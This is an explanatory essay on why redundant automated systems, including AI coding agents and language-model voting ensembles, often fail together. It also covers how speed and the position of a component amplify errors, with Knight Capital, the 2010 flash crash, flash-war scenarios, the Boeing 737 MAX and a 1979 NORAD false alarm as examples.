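The covariance can also be negative. As Ghanem notes, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that programs built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, be more reliable together than programs that fail independently. If one program fails only on long inputs and the other only on short ones, they never fail together. Putting a temperature gauge beside a pressure sensor helps in the same way, since flushing a pipe disturbs the pressure but not the temperature.

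Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a pair and that engineers have to measure it. Safety standards have usually called for a separate team or company to check the work. That separation is weak evidence of independence if both companies use the same AI model, or models trained on the same public code.

### Programs written to one specification

In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed using voting to protect against software faults. Several teams would write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer would run all the programs and take the majority answer. They called this *N-version programming*. Copies of one program would not help, since they would all contain the same bugs.

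In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and found that programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

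In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been superseded. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs. But the failures overlapped heavily. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 such cases would be expected if programs failed independently. The excess was much larger among programs in the same language. Those in Pascal, for example, produced 419 joint failures, when about three would be expected.

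Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

These averages exaggerate the improvement, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, and the groups' average of 131 is roughly a quarter lower than that. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting suppressed the bad program's failures very well, but it removed almost none of the failures where two members of a group shared the common mistake.

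That mistake came from two of the 15 conditions in the specification, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie nearly in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that covers them. The error turned up in programs by different agents in all three languages. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers once the program allows for rounding.

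In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured how much voting among programs improves reliability. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and scored the rest by whether they passed every remaining test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and rewording the instructions to the model made little difference.

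The failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a problem for safety systems, which exist to handle unusual situations. Programs that fail differently may still share a flaw. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most came from the same reasoning error.

They did not test the largest models, and better ones might fail in more varied ways. In their sample, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the others. But contest problems are short and precisely worded, so programmers working from vaguer instructions have more chances to misread them in the same way.

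Ron and colleagues call N-version programming a useful strategy, while Nogueira and colleagues call the gains modest. The difference comes partly from what voting is compared with. Voting compares well with an average program because it protects against a bad one that nobody has identified, but it compares less well with the best program available. No combination that Nogueira and colleagues tried beat the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in the strongest pairing. In the missile experiment, the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures, so any one of them did as well as the best group of three. A buyer who can identify the best program may not need voting, but identifying it may take a million tests.

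### Language models that make the same mistakes

Similar overlap appears when language models answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the agreement was 42%, against 13% by chance.

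Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain reliability by combining the best models on the market, because those models are the most likely to share their remaining errors.

The comparison with random choice overstates how much of this overlap comes from the models themselves. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so two people who had never met would also tend to pick the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and ten benchmarks, the overlap stayed above what they expected by chance. They also measured how differently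 each pair of models writes, by testing how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten the other's. The overlap was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones, so choosing dissimilar models may help, though they did not test any votes. Their baseline does not allow for some questions being harder for every model, which probably explains part of the remaining overlap.

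A study of forecasting found a higher figure, but it is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Spiro says 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters and describes the three models as a single oracle with some noise.

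But the method produces high correlations almost automatically. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If two forecasters ignored the questions and each picked numbers at random between 0.3 and 0.7, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, because both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that the models share a peculiar bias. It does show that averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error, whatever the cause.

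Newer models show the same overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On one set of 400 pairs, the three averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised accuracy to about 98%. The actual vote raised it to 93.3%, about a fifth of that gain.

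Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a pair, good judges will all disagree with it and seem to err together. Suppose that 4% of the key's answers are wrong and that each judge independently gets 4% of the pairs wrong. The judges' apparent errors would coincide about 6.5 times as often as they would if those apparent errors were independent, although the judges share no weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few errors in the key would matter much less for them.

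### How many independent votes a group is worth

Hossain and colleagues summarise a group by its *effective size*, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* (rho), it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Six leading models with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. As *n* grows, the effective size given by the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

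An estimate of how much redundancy helps has to use the correlation between the components' errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. But it bases this on how often their votes agreed, including when they were right, so five perfect models would count as one.

A larger effective size does not guarantee better decisions either. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to the six leading ones, the effective size doubled to 3.8 and the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A vote of just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was still more accurate, at 93.3%. The weaker models made different errors, but also many more. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

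*Odds Law* proves that as a committee grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 2% of cases mislead most voters, the majority of a large committee will be wrong in about 2% of cases, however many voters are added. But if hard cases reduce each voter's accuracy to 60%, which is still above half, a large enough committee will get nearly all of them right.

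Multiple-choice questions on Colombian law contain many misleading cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

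### The specification behind every copy

Suppose the chemical plant buys three programs from three companies, each based on a different AI model, and opens the valve when two of them agree. If the specification still contains the 3-bar rule, all three programs will vote to dump the batch whenever a technician replaces the sensor during production.

Using more programs, or more accurate ones, will not help if the specification is wrong. Ghanem notes of checks by AI models that comparing the finished program with its specification will not reveal an error in the specification. The programs' agreement may even do harm if an operator takes three matching outputs as strong evidence of a runaway reaction.

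Engineers can also apply redundancy to the specification, by having several people or models write it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a version in which a language model translates an informal task description into two deliberately different formal languages, in the hope that errors in one will not recur in the other. On one set of programming tasks, wrong specifications matched each other 25.2% of the time when they were in the same language and 21.9% when they were in different languages. On another set, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The second language exposes some translation mistakes, but if the original description leaves out sensor replacement, both specifications probably will too.

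This supports the second premise and also affects the estimate of *r*, the share of decisions that are still wrong after all checking. Redundancy often makes *r* much smaller. But a designer who multiplies the components' failure rates will usually underestimate *r*, and the calculation leaves out errors in the specification. Operating data can reveal those errors. A temperature gauge or a person who knows what the plant is for can also catch them, provided that either can stop the valve from opening.

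## How speed turns a small error into a large one

Speed does harm in two separate ways. A system that decides sooner has less evidence, so more of its decisions are wrong. Acting faster also leaves less time for a temperature gauge or a person to stop a wrong action, so the action does more damage.

Deciding early and acting fast can each happen without the other. A surgeon who has to operate before the test results arrive decides on little evidence, but makes only one decision. A payment program with a bug may send 1,000 wrong payments a second, and would send the same ones even if it spent an hour processing each one. In the formula *N* × *r* × *s*, deciding early raises *r*, the share of decisions that are wrong. Acting fast raises *N*, the number of decisions, and *s*, the share of errors that do large damage before anyone can correct them.

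### Less time, less evidence

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much evidence a decision needs to reach a given reliability. His *sequential test* takes in evidence one piece at a time and stops as soon as there is enough. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A head and a tail cancel out, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters.

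To be wrong 10% of the time, an observer has to keep tossing until the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other. An error rate of 1% requires odds of 99 to 1. In general, for an error rate α (alpha), the lead has to reach

ln((1 − α)/α) / ln 1.5

The coin's favoured side gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 tosses on the other with each toss, on average. The average length of the test is therefore the required lead divided by 0.2, multiplied by 1 − 2α to allow for the tests that end with a lead in the wrong direction:

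| Error rate | Lead required | Average number of tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 22 |
| 1% | 11.3 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 17.0 | 85 |

These figures are approximate because a lead must be a whole number of tosses. A real observer would wait for leads of 6, 12 and 18, which take about 25, 59 and 90 tosses and give error rates somewhat below the targets.

Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes only about 30 more tosses, so answering a little sooner makes a mistake much more likely. Someone who has to answer after 11 tosses and goes by the majority will be wrong about 25% of the time.

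If the program at the chemical plant gets ten readings a second, each as informative as one toss, it needs 8.5 seconds on average to reach an error rate of 0.1%. A real runaway reaction takes twenty seconds to burst the vessel, so a program that opens the valve within one second gives up accuracy for no benefit.

The calculation assumes independent evidence, and readings in quick succession are rarely independent. If flushing a pipe raises the pressure for half a second, a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second will record the same pulse 500 times. A program that treats these as 500 independent readings will calculate from one event that a runaway reaction is almost certain. The program has to wait until the pulse has passed or check the temperature gauge, and a faster sensor or processor does not remove that need.

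### Damage done before anyone can stop it

An error is contained only if it is corrected before it causes harm. At high speed, even a very low error rate can be hard to contain. A clerk who makes ten decisions an hour and errs once in 100,000 decisions will make one mistake in about five working years. A machine with the same error rate that makes 10,000 decisions a second errs every ten seconds. If its operators need two minutes to notice a problem and stop the machine, it will make about twelve errors in that time.

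This is the mild case, because it treats errors as isolated. Many faults persist once they appear and make every decision of the affected kind wrong. With such a fault, the same machine would make 1.2 million wrong decisions in those two minutes.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has a term for what matters here. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's *damage potential* as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could take corrective action. It depends on how hazardous the task is and on the time between the failure and the correction. For a persistent fault it is roughly

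wrong actions per second × harm per action × seconds until correction

Designers can therefore halve the total damage by halving the system's speed, the size of each action or the time taken to correct an error. The formula also covers cases where no single action does much harm. In those cases, the time to harm is how long small losses take to add up to one that is impractical to reverse.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

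Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault in one program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the fault to 2003 in its settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

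The program was an order router, which filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, nothing would have stopped Power Peg from sending more orders, but nobody was using it.

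In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails to staff that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them, so nobody acted on them.

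When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept trading to fill customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded their completion, but the router did not receive that information.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

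Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from.

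Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Both effects of speed appear here. The router did its damage by repeating one error at high speed, and more time to decide would not have restored the missing counter. The damage happened so fast that the technicians had to choose a repair before they knew the cause, and they chose the wrong one.

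Disconnecting the router would have been a simpler correction. It required no diagnosis, only a decision that something was badly wrong. If somebody had disconnected it after two minutes, Knight would have lost about $20 million at the day's average pace. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Wiener's remark about off switches applies almost exactly, because Knight could have switched the router off, but nobody knew in time that they should.

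Speed is why Knight's lapse cost $460 million instead of a few thousand dollars. A human trader who misread 212 orders would have bought the wrong shares 212 times and could have sold them by midday. But speed was not the only cause. Knight had an hour and a half of warning before the first faulty trade, a second technician could have found the missing code in July, and a test could have found the missing counter in 2005.

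### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses began in one firm's program, whereas in the flash crash two years earlier, the programs of many firms reacted to one another. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, wrote the main official account of the crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

Share prices had been falling all day on worries about European government debt. Fewer people than usual were offering to buy E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed.

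The program aimed to sell 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The heuristic was that when many contracts change hands, there are usually many buyers, so a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down.

Much of the early buying came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold very little for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began selling what they had just bought. Their sales added to the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), volume rose from about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes after 2:30 to about 248,000 in the five minutes after 2:40. A target of 9% of volume would have risen from about 6,600 contracts to 22,300, although buyers were becoming scarcer.

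In a simplified model of such a rule, every contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, as others pass it on. The program then sells 0.09*k* further contracts for each one it sold the minute before. Its sales settle at some level if *k* is below about 11, but above that they grow every minute until the order is complete or no buyers are left.

By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell 1.7% as they did, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. Meanwhile, other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

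At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

The most extreme prices came later, in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after large price moves so that staff could check the data for errors. During these pauses, some orders met only *stub quotes*, token offers at absurd prices that firms post to satisfy a rule requiring them to quote something. Some shares in large companies traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney reported that the crash briefly erased about $1 trillion of market value. Most prices had recovered by 3:00.

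### Disputes about the cause

According to the official account, no program malfunctioned. The selling program followed its rule, and the high-frequency traders' programs kept their holdings small, as their owners wanted. The error was treating trading volume as a sign of willing buyers on an afternoon when traders were repeatedly passing the same contracts among themselves.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, wrote four days after the crash that it saw no support for the idea that algorithmic trading in its futures had caused the crash. It suspected the stock exchanges' differing rules instead. CME Group had an obvious interest in the answer and wrote before the regulators had analysed the trades, but its explanation fits the chaos in individual shares better than the fall in futures.

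In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) examined, account by account, every E-mini trade on the day of the crash. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders made almost a third of all trades but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, too few to have caused or prevented a fall this large. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they find that the traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices collapsed. This is more worrying than a malfunction would have been, because nothing in the programs' earlier behaviour would have looked wrong.

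In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing large orders without intending to let them trade. If so, the crash was partly due to deliberate manipulation rather than error. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using every order in the exchange's records, including those that never became trades. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' earlier explanation consistent with the data.

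Aldrich and colleagues also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon, apart from the sudden plunge and rebound. Heavy automated traffic in a nervous market is therefore not enough to cause a crash. Their simulation suggests the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones who buy when they think a price is too low.

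### What the five-second pause did

If the next trade would move the price by more than six index points, the exchange's software stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders. An auction then set a new price and trading resumed.

At 2:45:27 the E-mini stood at 1,062, and within a second it fell to 1,056. The next trade would have taken it down another 6.5 points, so the pause began. Trading restarted at 1,056.75, and according to Kirilenko and colleagues, the price began to climb five seconds later. By 3:06 it was almost back to its 2:32 level.

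Nobody could have diagnosed the crash during the five-second pause. The most likely explanation for the recovery is that the pause let new buy orders collect before the next sale, whereas each earlier sale had gone through against whatever buy orders were left. The fund's trading supports this explanation. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the same selling rule did no visible harm once buyers had returned.

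Still, the evidence comes from one event that nobody can repeat. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 started to arrive late, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. But the data may have caught up only because of the pause, in which case the pause was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open.

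The automatic pauses in individual firms had the opposite effect from the exchange's pause, which stopped buyers and sellers alike. Each firm protected itself by withdrawing, while the orders to sell kept coming.

### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre fears the same thing could happen between armies. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warns that autonomous weapons and cyberweapons could produce a "flash war", in which accidents push a conflict out of control.

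A weapon that reacts faster has an advantage, so competing militaries want to remove the delay of asking a person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recalls a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about how to respond to an enemy whose machines make bad decisions but make them faster. A military facing such an enemy may feel forced to adopt automation even if it distrusts it.

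Each side can test its own weapons, but not how they will interact with the enemy's, which the enemy keeps secret. The opposing machines therefore interact for the first time in a real confrontation. If the machines escalate, they may do so faster than any commander can respond.

In a hypothetical case, two navies have armed drones on opposite sides of a strait. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. Each side has sensibly programmed its own drones to defend one another, so every shot draws two in reply, and each round of replies takes two seconds. The tenth round, twenty seconds after the mistake, consists of 1,024 shots. A commander who needs two minutes to learn what has happened will find out only after the battle is over.

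Common-cause failures would make this worse. A soldier who misjudges a target makes a mistake in one place, but Scharre points out that weapons of one type share their flaws, so large numbers of them could fail at once, possibly attacking their own side.

The comparison with markets holds for the main mechanism, because both involve secret, fast programs that respond to each other's actions. But the market's remedy isn't available in war. All E-mini trades pass through one exchange, which could stop every trader at the same moment. No one has that authority over two armies, and as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, there is no way to call a timeout. If one navy paused its drones by itself, the other side would keep shooting, just as other firms can keep selling when one stops buying.

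Markets can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Even in markets this has limits, since Knight had to bear its loss. In war, nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. In both respects, comparing war to markets makes war look safer than it would be.

Other differences make runaway escalation less likely between armed forces than in markets. High-frequency trading programs trade all day and have millions of chances to react badly, whereas armed forces facing each other in peacetime almost never fire. Drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and drones run out of ammunition, so the doubling in the strait would stop when the nearby drones had fired what they carried. Cyberweapons have neither limit, so they are closer to the market case. After a clash between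 machines, governments would still have to decide whether to go to war. They could treat the exchange of fire as an accident, though with sailors dead they might not want to.

### Would armies ever be that fast?

The argument assumes that war will be fought at machine speed, which some critics doubt will ever happen. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 essay, argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plentiful data, repeated practice and stable rules. War offers few of these, because it is rare and confused and the enemy tries to make past data misleading. The essay predicts that automation will create more work for people in military organisations, because somebody has to supply the data, repair the software and decide what the machines should do.

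The essay draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could make its software trustworthy. The programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, and could never test the system under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

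The essay's general forecast about AI was too sceptical, but building better models does not by itself provide realistic tests of a war that has not happened. Its argument is strongest against the idea of whole armies running by themselves, but a flash war needs only some fast weapons in key positions on both sides. Scharre notes that since the 1980s navies have had defensive systems that can fire automatically.

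Parnas's objection also does not remove the worry. If nobody can make such software trustworthy, a cautious government will not deploy it, but a frightened one might, and its weapons would then make more errors. A slow and disorganised command would take longer to correct those errors, while a drone that has permission to fire would act just as quickly. The critics give good reasons to think that flash wars are less likely than Scharre fears, but they give little reason to think that commanders could stop one.

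### When delay is the greater danger

Speed also prevents harm, sometimes in situations where a person would react too slowly. Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 21 metres before braking, and hits the child at about 40 km/h. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops the car almost 9 metres short of the child.

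The automatic system could spend 0.9 seconds examining the object before braking and still stop in time. A fast machine can therefore gather more evidence than a slow one before the same deadline, which reverses the first effect of speed. The error at the chemical plant came from the program acting as soon as it could instead of using the time left before the vessel would burst.

In missile defence, a warship may face several missiles from different directions, with too little time for a person to approve each shot. Scharre worries about a flash war but accepts that people can't be in the loop there. Firing without human approval can mean hitting the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in what he describes as a couple of fratricide incidents, or attacks on their own side.

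Whether to wait depends on what the delay costs and what it reveals. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra harm that waiting does if it is real, *F* the harm of acting on a false alarm, and *g* the share of false alarms that the wait would expose. Waiting is better on average if

(1 − *p*) × *g* × *F* > *p* × *D*

The vessel at the chemical plant takes twenty seconds to burst, so waiting 8.5 seconds does no extra harm. *D* is therefore zero, and the program should wait. If it waited two minutes for the operator, *D* would be the full harm of an explosion, which is far worse than the spoiled batches.

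Delay is the greater danger when harm is growing quickly and a needless action would do little damage, as is usually the case with braking a car. At Knight, stopping the router would have meant missing some trades, while letting it run cost about $10 million a minute.

A ship's crew can face two decisions within a minute: whether to let a machine shoot down an incoming missile, and whether to strike back at the port the missile seemed to come from. If the crew waits to be sure about the missile, the ship may sink, so there is a strong reason to let the machine shoot. Striking back can wait, because the port will still be there in an hour. By then the crew may have learned that the missile came from somewhere else, or that there was no missile.

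## Errors in positions that control irreversible actions

The damage an error does also depends on where the faulty component is in the system. A program that makes thousands of wrong decisions a second may harm nobody if its output goes only into a log, while one wrong sensor reading can bring down an aircraft if a motor acts on it.

### What makes a position key

An engineer can make a key position less dangerous without changing the component that holds it. At the chemical plant, the engineer could require confirmation from a temperature gauge before the program opens the valve. The program could instead sound an alarm and leave the valve to an operator, but the operator would respond too late to a real runaway reaction. Or the valve could empty the vessel into a cooled holding tank, from which workers could pump a good batch back, making the action reversible. The program would misjudge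 flushed pipes as often as before, but its errors would do little harm.

What a component can control depends on how it is connected to the others. At Knight Capital, a single yes-or-no setting could start Power Peg, but the account limit could not stop the router.

A 46-cent computer chip held a key position in June 1980, when its failure led to American bomber crews being sent to their aircraft. A leading language model does not hold a key position if it drafts a report that a committee will check and discuss for a month.

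### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some flight conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because a wing loses lift when this angle is too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

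The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, explained the design of MCAS in its 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser when the measured angle passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Repeating the movement made sense when the nose really was too high, but a broken sensor can read high for a whole flight, causing MCAS to keep pushing the nose down.

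On 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout Lion Air flight 610. After take-off from Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the pilots brought it back up. Later, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died when the aircraft hit the Java Sea.

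On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the pilots apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash the motor was working again, which suggests that somebody had reconnected it to bring the nose up. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

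Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. Boeing chose the rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it, in effect relying on them as the independent check.

The pilots were less independent of the sensor fault than Boeing assumed. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The same fault therefore moved the stabiliser and made it harder for the pilots to work out why it was moving.

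Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes a House of Representatives investigation, which reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". A single MCAS movement lasted about ten seconds. CBS News dates the test result to 2012 and reports that a Boeing employee questioned the reliance on one sensor.

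Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have kept MCAS off on both flights. Their readings differed by 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so at least one sensor had to be wrong each time. Software can't tell from two readings which one is wrong, but it can leave MCAS off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The revised software keeps MCAS off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and lets it move the stabiliser only once each time the angle rises.

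The human check worked once, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's investigators listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. Removing any of the others would also have made the crash less likely. But pilots saved only one flight in three, which made them far too weak a safeguard against a fault that one sensor could cause.

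### A test program and a failed chip

In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected data from satellites and radars used to detect Soviet missiles. It sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and to two other command posts, one of them in the Pentagon. A Soviet missile launched from land would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less time.

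On 9 November 1979, screens at these posts showed a mass attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alert lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

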